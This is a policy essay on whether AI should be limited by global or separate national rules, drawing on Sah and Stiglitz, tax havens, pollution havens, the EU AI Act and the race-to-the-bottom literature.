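Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analyse a closely related choice between two ways for a pair of fallible reviewers to screen a mixture of good and bad projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either reviewer approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve. Separate jurisdictions form a polyarchy for any project that can move, because a developer whom one government refuses can ask another.

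Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The polyarchy then approves 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy approves 64% of the good ones and 4% of the bad. Which is better depends on how much a bad project loses. Suppose 99 projects in 100 are good and gain 1 each, and the other is bad. If the bad project would lose 10, the polyarchy gains an average of 0.91 per proposed project and the hierarchy 0.63. If it would lose 1,000, the polyarchy loses 2.65 per project while the hierarchy still gains 0.23. A rare disaster can therefore justify a second veto if it is large enough, even when almost every project is beneficial. Sah and Stiglitz add that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect the others.

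A hierarchy in this sense does not need a world government. If five independent governments agreed that a dangerous training run required approval from all of them, and each approved 20% of bad runs, only 0.032% of bad runs would go ahead. Diversity would then protect against a weakest-link harm, because a developer would need five permissions instead of one. But if each government approved 80% of good runs, only 33% of good runs would go ahead. The governments would also need to be able to stop a developer that started without permission.

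### Capture

An interest group that wants to control a global rule has only one authority to win over. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours warns mainly of would-be dictators, who could seize the power concentrated in institutions set up to stop the misuse of powerful technologies. Commercial capture is a more ordinary danger, because a leading AI company would profit from a worldwide safety standard that only it could afford to meet. If some jurisdictions stayed outside the standard, competitors could survive there, and customers elsewhere could see what products they were missing.

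Having many authorities also means having some weak ones. A company that wants lax rules everywhere has to persuade every government, so having many governments protects global rules from capture. But a company that needs only one place to work can choose the government with the fewest inspectors and the least money, where it can more easily buy its way out of those rules.

### Tyranny without a refuge

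In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian regime could last indefinitely. Most past ones did not, and in extracts on the blog Econlib (2005) he attributes much of this to succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. To survive, a regime needs new leaders who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must let potential leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn undermines their belief. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant.

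Outside countries also overthrow tyrannies by force. 80,000 Hours notes that foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that a global regime would have no rival to serve as an example to its subjects. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he objects that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving.

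On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could be used to justify uniting the world, and that unification could be the greater threat, though he says nobody should lose sleep over this. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. Somin guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. These estimates are for different outcomes and periods, and they are mostly guesswork. All three sources still take a fairly small probability seriously because the regime might never end. Bostrom wants stronger global institutions for a similar reason.

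Refuges and rivals do not always help. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than seventy years beside a free and much richer South Korea. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and refuge across the border helped only those who could reach it.

The strength of this view depends largely on how much power an AI limit would require. Bostrom admits that his remedies could help tyrants, but an agency that only inspected large data centres would leave national armies, courts and newspapers in place. Caplan could fairly reply that agencies grow, especially after a frightening incident, but the danger would then come from that later growth, which governments could still resist.

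Without limits on AI, the world might also lose its many jurisdictions. 80,000 Hours describes how a state with far better AI than its rivals could dominate them by conquest or threats, and how an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death, which would solve Caplan's problem of succession. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, observes that power is still spread quite widely, with no country earning more than a quarter of the world's income, but fears that advanced AI could change this. If so, an agreement that prevented any state from racing ahead might preserve many separate jurisdictions. Someone who fears a global tyranny therefore has reason both to support some international limits and to distrust them.

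### Learning from differences

Ostrom's field illustrates how hard it is to design good rules in advance. Researchers have found 27 types of rules about who may use a shared resource such as a forest or fishery, and more than 100 about how much users may take, when and by what means. Communities combine these in far too many ways for anyone to calculate which is best, so Ostrom regards every change of rules as an experiment. A single authority experiments on everybody at once, learns slowly and has nothing to compare the result with, whereas neighbours with different rules can compare results and copy whatever works.

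As jurisdictions copy one another's rules, they gradually lose the independence that protects them from all making the same mistake. If every jurisdiction adopts the rule that has worked best so far, all of them are exposed when circumstances change and the rule stops working.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments can learn a lot from each other's policies, but sometimes learn little. At the end of 2020, Britain decided to delay second vaccine doses for up to twelve weeks, while most countries were waiting three or four. Protection held up well, and Canada and others lengthened their intervals. The lesson from Sweden was much less clear. It kept its primary schools open in the spring of 2020, when most of Europe closed them. Sweden had far more deaths per head than Norway or Finland that year, yet over the first three years its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. People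 still disagree about what this implies, because the countries also differed in household size, the timing of outbreaks and how cautiously people behaved without orders.

A deliberate experiment within one country gave a clearer answer. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments and reported in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Differences between jurisdictions are less informative than such a trial unless someone arranges a fair comparison. AI regulators might learn more by agreeing to measure the same incidents than by just having different laws.

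### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is a famous case of one regulator avoiding another's mistake. A West German company began selling the sedative in 1957, and it was soon on sale in dozens of countries, where many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration received an application to sell it in the United States. She found the safety evidence unsatisfactory and kept asking for more. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had fewer than twenty known cases, mostly from samples that the American distributor had given to doctors.

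If one authority had approved thalidomide for the whole world, American mothers would have taken it too. But if that authority had been Kelsey's agency, the drug would have harmed almost nobody. The case shows that separate regulators can contain an error, but not that they make fewer errors. A strict regulator can also err by refusing good drugs. In the 1970s, critics of the American agency complained that patients in the United States waited years longer than British patients for useful new medicines.

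The comparison with AI is also weak in one important respect. Thalidomide harmed the children of women who took it, so a country could protect itself fairly well by refusing to allow sales. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that reached Australia's Medicare portal did not need Australia's permission. And although the world learned from having different rules, children in the countries that had approved the drug were harmed in the process.

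### Europe's many states

Some historians credit political division with a much larger benefit. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth became possible because no empire reunited Europe after the fall of Rome. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), emphasises that thinkers persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory, while a network of scholars spread their ideas across borders. For example, the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned the publication of his works, but a printer in Leiden published his last book, *Two New Sciences*, in 1638.

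Leiden served as a regulatory haven, and few people today would regret it. But a haven protects whatever someone elsewhere wants to suppress. If a jurisdiction allowed the publication of a genuinely dangerous open-weight model, it would defeat other governments' restrictions in the same way.

Europe's division also came with wars, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people, and two world wars that rivalry between European states led to. The growth thesis is hard to test, since there is only one history to study and other divided regions, such as India for long periods, did not industrialise first. Even if the thesis is correct, Europe's rulers fought for centuries with weapons that could not destroy the continent. Similar competition might be far more dangerous between states with engineered pathogens or uncontrollable AI.

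### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The main objection to relying on diversity is that trial and error works only if the damage stays roughly where the trial took place and people survive to learn from it. Ostrom largely accepts this. Her calculation applies to "relatively separable" fisheries, and she warns that local users may be unable to protect a larger shared resource, because they have no incentive to restrain themselves when they cannot exclude outsiders who ignore their rules. An AI system that could cause a worldwide disaster would be an extreme case, because a single failure could harm every jurisdiction even if a hundred earlier experiments had gone well.

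Defenders of diversity can reply that a mistaken global rule may be just as hard to undo. In 1961 a United Nations convention placed cannabis in its most restrictive category, for drugs considered especially dangerous and of little medical value. The UN's drug commission did not remove it from that category until December 2020, when it voted 27 to 25 to follow a recommendation from World Health Organization experts. By then Uruguay and Canada had legalised cannabis in defiance of the treaties, and other countries could see the results.

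Still, governments did eventually correct the classification. A mistaken ban on AI could lead to many deaths by delaying good medicines, but the survivors could repeal it, whereas extinction would be permanent. The reply is stronger when the mistake is to permit something dangerous. If every government relied on the same test for dangerous abilities and the test missed one, they could all approve the same dangerous system. Uniformity would then cause the irreversible harm it was supposed to prevent. This is a good reason for governments to use several testing methods even if they all agree on what to forbid.

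### What to share and what to vary

Both sides could accept a common floor for harm that crosses borders and cannot be undone. A common floor is a minimum rule that every member of an agreement applies, though any member may be stricter. Governments might agree, for example, that no laboratory may train a system above a certain size without showing that it can contain the system, while each government runs its own tests. They could leave most other questions, such as how schools use AI or who pays when it gives bad medical advice, to individual jurisdictions. Mistakes on these questions mostly hurt people in the jurisdiction that made them, and its legislature can correct the rule.

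Ostrom favours polycentric systems, by which she means systems with several authorities at different scales, rather than many small ones with nothing above them. In Maine, groups of lobster fishers known as harbour gangs decide who may fish in their waters, while state law protects breeding lobsters along the entire coast. When Ostrom wrote, Maine needed only about six patrol officers for 6,800 lobster fishers. In Washington State's salmon fisheries, the state's involvement made it safe for each local group to conserve fish, because each group knew that the others were doing the same.

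When lobster stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many fishers were breaking the rules, the state of Maine could threaten to close the fishery. Countries have no government above them that could make such a threat, so they would have to enforce a common minimum standard on each other.

They would also disagree about which harms belong under it. A government might regard publishing a model's parameters as a domestic matter of free expression. But people abroad can copy the file within hours, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

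## The view that competition between jurisdictions need not lower standards

A common floor may be unnecessary if governments have good reasons to keep strict rules while their neighbours loosen theirs. For decades, researchers have looked in labour and environmental law for the race to the bottom that many people expect, in which competition for business lowers standards everywhere. They have found less evidence of it than the theory would suggest.

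### How a race would work

Suppose two jurisdictions each host half of an industry under strict safety rules, and each earns $50 million a year from it in taxes and wages. Looser rules would save the firms money but cause $30 million of damage a year in any jurisdiction that adopted them. A race would then go as follows:

1. The first jurisdiction loosens its rules, and all the firms in the second move there. The first now earns $100 million and suffers $30 million of damage, so it is left with $70 million. The second earns nothing.
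2. The second jurisdiction loosens its rules to the same level and wins back its half of the industry. Each now earns $50 million and suffers $30 million of damage, which leaves $20 million.
3. Neither can afford to restore strict rules alone, because its firms would leave again. Both are stuck at $20 million, although they had $50 million when both were strict.

If the rules can be loosened further, countries keep loosening them until another cut would do more damage than the business it attracts is worth. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. OUPblog points out that no country gains a substantial advantage in the end, not even the first to defect.

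In *Negative and Positive Integration in the Political Economy of European Welfare States*, the political scientist Scharpf (1995) feared that competition would push European countries down to a level of protection none of them wanted. His main example is child labour in the United States early in the twentieth century. The Supreme Court did not let states ban or tax goods that children had made in neighbouring states, so a state that restricted child labour put its own factories at a disadvantage. Congress could solve the problem with a federal law only after the Court changed its doctrine in 1937. Scharpf overstates the case when he writes that competition prevented all states from acting, since most had set a minimum age for factory work by 1910. But several southern states with large textile industries kept weak laws for much longer.

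Scharpf's *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration* (1997) gives more recent examples. Britain deregulated its labour market, the Netherlands relaxed its limits on temporary employment, and Germany removed job security in firms with ten or fewer employees. France reduced employers' social insurance contributions, while Germany and Sweden cut sick pay. These governments were watching each other, but they all faced high unemployment and might have made many of the same changes without competition from other countries.

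### Why firms may stay where they are

In the example above, every firm moves as soon as it finds looser rules elsewhere. If only a fraction m of firms would move, the first jurisdiction to loosen its rules attracts business worth $50 million times m and suffers $30 million of damage. Loosening therefore pays only if m is greater than 0.6. The same threshold applies to a jurisdiction deciding whether to match a rival's looser rules, so if fewer than 60% of firms would move, neither government has a reason to start a race or join one.

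Most firms weigh much besides regulation when choosing where to operate. If a strict rule adds 2% to a manufacturer's costs, but moving would add 5% because the new location has fewer engineers, slower courts and less reliable electricity, the manufacturer will stay. This argument is strong for rules of moderate cost. It is weaker for a rule that would delay a frontier AI model by six months, because the developer could lose much of its lead over competitors. It fails for a ban, because the firm cannot do the banned work there at all, however good the local engineers are.

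The threshold also depends on who suffers the damage. If nine-tenths of it falls on people abroad, the host bears only $3 million of it and gains from loosening its rules once more than 6% of firms would move. A race to loosen rules therefore requires far less mobility among firms when the hazard crosses borders than it does for factory safety, where the injured workers live and often vote in the jurisdiction that sets the rule.

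Openness to trade can raise standards. In a theoretical model, *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, finds that every country chooses stricter labour rules under globalisation than it would in isolation, because trade makes people richer and richer people want more protection. A country can also pass some of the cost on to foreign consumers of the final product. Standards can still worsen at the margin when more countries join the world economy, depending on whom a country competes with. *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom* finds that whether poorer countries exporting to rich ones race to the bottom depends on how demand in the rich countries responds to price, the relative sizes of the large exporters, and the share of the market that small exporters supply.

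### When a large market exports its standards

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described the "California effect". California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to avoid losing such a large market. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers that already met American standards supported stricter ones in Europe, where some of their competitors were less prepared.

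Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a jurisdiction can set standards for the world without a treaty if it meets five conditions. It needs a large market, officials able to enforce complicated rules, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to local consumers, and it must be impractical for companies to make a separate version for each market.

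The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it from the EU. Complying with an EU testing rule would cost it $200 million if it applied the rule to a single worldwide model and $300 million if it built a separate EU version, so it would apply the rule worldwide. If worldwide compliance also lost it $1 billion in sales elsewhere, because the safer model was slower or refused more requests, it would build the EU version. If both options cost more than $2 billion, it would leave the EU.

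Separate versions of software are fairly cheap to produce. A developer can add a filter for European users, or release a model in Europe a few months late. If the EU required a change to the training itself, a separate version would need its own training run, which makes worldwide compliance more likely. But the developer could still withhold the model from Europe altogether.

### Pollution havens

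Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* traces the modern debate to the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put firms in the United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in Mexico, where environmental rules were laxer. Critics predicted that polluting factories would move to Mexico. Frankel's *The Environment and Globalization* (2003) surveyed the research and found little statistical evidence that, on average across countries, openness to trade undermined environmental regulation through a race to the bottom.

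In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker report that US manufacturing emissions of major air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, while output grew substantially. Most of the decline came from factories making the same products with less pollution, mainly because of stricter regulation, rather than from sending the dirtiest work abroad. The World Bank reached a similar conclusion about the race to the bottom in its 2020 development report, according to BRINK News' *Upending Conventional Wisdom on Pollution, Trade and the Race to the Bottom*.

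Regulation does move some production, however. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), studied trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, this rise in cost accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade.

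A single hazardous activity can move much more readily than manufacturing as a whole. When the United States tightened its air quality standard for lead in 2009, exports of used car batteries to Mexico rose sharply. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), found that Mexican recycling plants increased production and that babies born within two miles of them were less healthy than those born slightly farther away. Battery recycling was well suited to relocation because the new rule was expensive to meet, the batteries were easy to transport, and plants already existed across the border. An average over all industries would hide such a case, and a limit on hazardous AI would apply to a similarly narrow activity.

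### Labour standards

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested the theory on workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively. They measured how well governments respected these rights in practice, using data on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. For each country, they calculated how well its competitors treated workers, giving most weight to competitors that exported similar products in large volumes.

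Earlier studies had found evidence of a race to the bottom, but they had counted any tendency of countries to move together as evidence, even when standards rose. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore looked only at cases where competitors' practices had worsened overall. Because countries influence each other, they also used the ideology and level of democracy of competing governments to isolate the competitors' influence.

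A race to the bottom would have produced a clearly positive relationship between a country's practices and those of its competitors. The estimate was 0.004 in the first dataset, with a standard error of 0.025, and −0.025 in the second, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither differs significantly from zero. Many other versions of the analysis gave the same result. One showed weak evidence of a race, but its product categories were so broad that exporters of wood products and exporters of steel counted as competitors.

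Union rights worsened in many countries over these decades, so the study is evidence about the cause of the decline, not evidence that standards held up. It also covers only competition for export markets. The Argentine government's offer to AI companies was closer to competition for foreign investment, and whether that kind of competition lowers standards is still an open question. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) did find a race when they compared countries by their attractiveness to investors, but their method did not separate falling standards from rising ones.

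Competition may also keep a standard from rising, which leaves no decline to measure. In *Trade Competition and Pollution Standards* (1999), Gareth Porter accepts that rich countries have not raced to the bottom on pollution, but argues that industrialising countries can get "stuck at the bottom" because each fears losing exports or investment if it tightens its rules first. If fear of competitors holds a country back, it should improve its standards once its competitors improve theirs. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for this pattern as indirect evidence and did not find it. Porter's argument still seems more relevant to AI than a race to the bottom, since most governments have no strict limit on hazardous AI work to loosen.

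### Product rules and process rules

Scharpf distinguishes rules about products from rules about the process of making them. A product rule might ban lead paint on toys. The government can apply it to every toy sold in its territory, wherever the factory is, so the rule doesn't put domestic manufacturers at a disadvantage. A process rule might limit working hours in toy factories. Identical toys can come from factories with very different hours, and a government that limits hours but cannot keep out toys made under longer ones exposes its own factories to cheaper competition.

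The California and Brussels effects are therefore strongest for product rules, while Scharpf's downward spiral mainly threatens process rules. Child labour laws faced this threat because American states could regulate their own factories but could not exclude goods made in other states. Union rights are also a process rule, so Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's result suggests that such rules do not always give way to trade competition.

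A government can directly regulate a process that takes place on its own territory. In the 1990s, EU law allowed construction firms from Portugal, Britain and Ireland to work on German, French or Austrian sites while paying the wages of their home countries. A 1996 directive then let the host countries insist on their own minimum wages, as Scharpf describes. Governments can also make access to their market depend on how goods are produced abroad. A 2021 American law presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region are made with forced labour, and bars them unless the importer can prove otherwise. But such a law affects only producers who want to sell in that market, and officials have to find out what happened in factories they may be unable to visit.

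### What the EU can demand of foreign AI developers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require a provider to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, but losing the European market might cost it far more.

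Some of these obligations cover how a model is built. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks from both development and use. A provider must also respect EU copyright law in training, even if the training happens on another continent. The Act therefore lets the EU regulate work abroad by threatening to exclude products from its market.

*Red Teaming AI Policy (2025)* nevertheless argues that developers still have opportunities for arbitrage. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes how a company could work in a permissive jurisdiction and reach customers in a restrictive one through intermediaries. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and it excludes systems built only for military purposes. If a company trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only for its own research there, the Commission could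 do almost nothing to stop it.

A limit on dangerous training or internal use is thus a process rule, and market access is a weak way to enforce it against a developer that can do without the market. But training a frontier model is expensive, and most developers need customers in rich countries to pay for it. As long as that is true, the EU may have considerable influence over how they train their models.

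### A game between governments and companies

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how governments and companies respond to each other. It begins with a local game, in which one government treats the rest of the world as fixed and decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still supplying customers in that country. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or with companies leaving.

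Google Books shows how evasion can succeed. Google scanned books in the United States, where the courts accepted its fair use defence, and made the service available in Europe. Google arguably escaped European copyright liability because it had done the scanning outside Europe. The AI Act's copyright rule is meant to stop AI developers from doing the same with training data.

Congress has responded to a similar gap in data law. In 2016 an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in a European data centre to the US government. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data they hold anywhere in the world if a court orders it. A similar law could require American AI companies to obey American training limits in foreign data centres. It would still apply to a company that moved only its machines abroad, but not to one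 that also moved its legal seat, owners and staff beyond the reach of American courts.

In the global game, companies can also influence the rules of other countries. Lancieri and colleagues describe a form of regulatory capture in which a company that saves money by moving shares the savings with its new host, through jobs and taxes, to encourage the host to keep its rules loose. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives, much as the race model predicts.

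Lancieri and colleagues identify four possible global outcomes. Which one occurs depends mainly on how much governments disagree about the rules and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere. The last column of the table applies their framework to a limit on dangerous training.

| Outcome | When it arises | Their example | Effect on a training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Rules differ, but adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection | Each limit covers work in its own territory |
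| Harmonisation | Governments find their differences too costly | Merger control | Members share a common floor |
| Brussels effect | One large market is strict and others do not insist on their own rules | USB-C chargers on iPhones | The limit reaches developers that sell in that market |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China | Each bloc has its own limit and little influence over the others |

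Their framework fits AI products better than secret or internal projects, since it assumes companies that want to sell.

### Where AI law stands now

In a 2025 summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for matters such as data and computing infrastructure and cooperate only where agreement brings clear economic benefits. They consider a worldwide Brussels effect unlikely, partly because Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe. They also see the Trump administration's removal of federal safety rules as an invitation for companies to move to the United States.

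American states did not lower their AI standards when the federal government did. The Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and California, where several leading developers are based, adopted a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI that September. Terms.Law (2026) reports that Anthropic and one of its competitors both backed an audit law in Illinois, and quotes an Anthropic official who said that "transparency and self-reporting" were no longer sufficient. These events are hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom. But the same competitor urged New York's governor to match California's standard rather than exceed it. Companies that want uniform rules can help raise weak standards while discouraging states from adopting stricter ones.

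Wu (2025) views competition within countries less favourably, arguing that AI regulation in China and the United States is becoming more fragmented and that technology companies exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests.

Current law on AI products most resembles a set of local regimes, fragmented between China and the West and partly harmonised among American states. Companies mostly adapt their products to each market or delay them, so the Brussels effect is at most partial.

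Dangerous training and internal use most closely match the first ending of the local game, in which governments have hardly regulated at all. California's law is a partial exception. It requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but it does not forbid training such models.

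## How tax havens and data havens arose and what limits them

Researchers have found little of the expected race to the bottom, partly because factories are expensive to move. Profits and data are much cheaper to move, and some jurisdictions have built a large part of their economies on attracting them.

### What a tax haven sells

A tax haven may offer foreigners a low tax rate, secrecy about who owns what, or a legal seat for a company that does no real business there. New Jersey and then Delaware began selling legal seats to out-of-state companies in the late nineteenth century. Switzerland's 1934 banking law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs. The Cayman Islands passed their laws on banks and trusts in the 1960s, when they had roughly 10,000 inhabitants.

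Small states have little to lose from a low tax rate. A small country whose own companies earn $1 billion a year would lose $200 million by cutting its tax on profits from 25% to 5%, but if the low rate attracted $20 billion of foreign profits, it would collect $1 billion on those. A country whose companies earn $1 trillion would lose $200 billion from the same cut and would need $4 trillion of foreign profits to make up for it. Havens also collect fees. The British Virgin Islands, with fewer than 40,000 people, have for years drawn more than half of their government revenue from financial services, mainly from fees on companies.

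The best tax rate for a haven is usually above zero, because shifting profits costs companies something. Haufler and Kato's *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models havens that aim only to maximize tax revenue. A company shifts a share (tₙ − tₕ)/δ of its profits to each haven, where tₙ is the home tax rate, tₕ is the haven's rate, and δ measures how difficult shifting is. In this model, a haven collects the most revenue by charging half the home rate. If the home rate is 24% and δ is 0.6, a haven that charges 12% attracts 20% of a company's profits and collects 2.4% of the company's total profits in tax. At 4%, it would attract a third of the profits but collect only 1.3% of the total. If shifting cost nothing, companies would shift profits only to the haven with the lowest rate, and competition would push the havens' rates down to zero.

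### How a profit gets to Bermuda

Suppose an American software group makes $100 million a year in Germany, where it would owe tax of about 30%, or $30 million. The group assigns the rights to its software to a subsidiary in Bermuda, which charges no tax on profits in this example. The money then moves in two steps:

1. The German subsidiary pays $90 million in royalties to a Dutch subsidiary for the use of the software. This leaves it with a profit of $10 million, on which it owes $3 million.
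2. The Dutch subsidiary pays $88 million of this to Bermuda for the same rights. It keeps $2 million and owes 25% of that, or $0.5 million.

The group's tax bill falls from $30 million to $3.5 million, although its programmers, customers and servers have not moved. Routing the royalties through the Netherlands helps because Germany taxes royalties paid directly to Bermuda but generally exempts those paid to a related company elsewhere in the EU, and until 2021 the Netherlands did not tax royalties paid abroad. Groups can also shift profits by having subsidiaries lend to each other at high interest or sell each other goods at artificial prices.

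These arrangements require expensive lawyers and accountants. *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, by Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, uses British tax returns to estimate that setting up the structure costs 1.5% of a company's true taxable profit and using it costs another 3%. At those rates, the software group would spend $4.5 million to save $26.5 million.

### How much profit moves

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that multinational companies shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries, about $616 billion, to tax havens in 2015. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and companies from other countries shifted about a quarter.

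One method of estimating shifted profits compares profits with wages. In tax havens, local firms typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages, but foreign firms in Ireland make $8. If foreign firms in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profits, while local firms make 35 cents per dollar of wages, the method counts $3.5 billion of the foreign firms' profits as genuine and $76.5 billion as shifted.

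Differences in machinery and research explain little of the gap in profitability between foreign and local firms. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in capital account for at most a tenth of it, and only 8% of the research staff at American companies' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014. A separate calculation from cross-border payments gave a similar total for shifted profits. The estimate may be too low, because the "local" firms include multinationals with headquarters in the haven, which may also be shifting profits in.

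Studies of individual firms usually find less profit shifting than studies of whole countries. The firm-level studies suggest that each extra percentage point of tax reduces the profits a company reports by slightly more than 1%, while the country-level studies find a fall of 2.5% to 5.2%. Bilicka and colleagues show that much of this difference arises because most firm-level studies leave out companies that report no taxable profit, many of which had shifted all their profits abroad. In British data, they find a fall of 2.4% with these companies included, but only 1.3% without them. Company databases also miss most profits. When Tørsløv and colleagues added up the profits of Apple's subsidiaries in one widely used database, they found only €2 billion of the company's €55.3 billion profit in 2016.

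The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that a 2018 version of the estimate confused tax evasion with ordinary competition between developed countries, which it compared to rich New Yorkers moving to Florida. Most profit shifting is indeed not evasion, and the list of havens includes Belgium and the Netherlands. But New Yorkers who move to Florida live there, while most of the work that generates the shifted profits is done outside the havens.

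### How banking secrecy weakened

Individuals have used tax havens mainly to hide money. Until the 2010s, a tax authority that wanted information from a foreign bank generally had to request it case by case and give grounds for suspicion, which was hard to do when the account was secret.

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30% of the interest, dividends and certain other payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks can do without American investments, so even banks in countries with strict secrecy laws had a strong reason to comply. Their governments signed agreements that let them.

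FATCA reduced one common form of evasion, in which Americans send money to a haven and invest it back home as if they were foreigners. *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion* (Andrews, 2019) reports that investment in American securities from havens fell by 21%, or $15.3 billion, between 2012 and 2015. *Counteracting offshore tax evasion* (D'avino) found that deposits at American banks' branches in havens also fell. But some people moved money into property and art, which banks do not report, and the number of Americans renouncing their citizenship rose from under 1,000 in 2009 to more than 4,000 in 2015.

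Other governments agreed in 2014 to exchange account information automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify accounts held by foreign residents and report them to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the owners' home countries every year. The standard has no penalty comparable to FATCA's, and the pressure on havens came from the G20 group of large economies, which had threatened in 2009 to sanction uncooperative jurisdictions, and later from an EU blacklist.

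*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by 11.5% in the short term. A study summarised by the EU Tax Observatory found that automatic exchange of information reduced deposits by 25% on average, and that exchange on request had a much smaller effect. Falling deposits are an imperfect measure of success because money can stay offshore and still become visible to tax authorities. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of the standard's first ten years, reports that total offshore wealth did not fall, but that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

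Other countries may do less well than Denmark, which has a capable tax authority. The wealth that havens report is still about 40% below estimates of what they hold. In leaked data from an Isle of Man bank, the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. Funds, trust companies and other small firms had to report it instead, and clients controlled some of the firms that were supposed to report them.

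Havens that sign the standard do not always enforce it. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) compared how strictly countries applied it and tracked bank transfers to Norway. According to Parrinello, strict enforcement increased the return of money from havens by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect.

The United States has not joined the standard, and Casi and colleagues found that it became an attractive place for foreigners' deposits. It had forced banks around the world to disclose account information, but it became something of a haven itself, and no other government could threaten it with a 30% charge.

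### The Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to combat money laundering, publishes lists of jurisdictions with inadequate controls. The Task Force does not fine listed countries, but it can ask its members to restrict business with them, and foreign banks examine their transactions more closely.

The first list, in June 2000, named fifteen jurisdictions. One was Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that had licensed some 400 banks, most of which existed only as a name and a shared mailbox. Task Force members agreed on countermeasures against Nauru in late 2001. Nauru then abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005. By October 2006 every listed jurisdiction had changed its laws enough for the Task Force to remove it.

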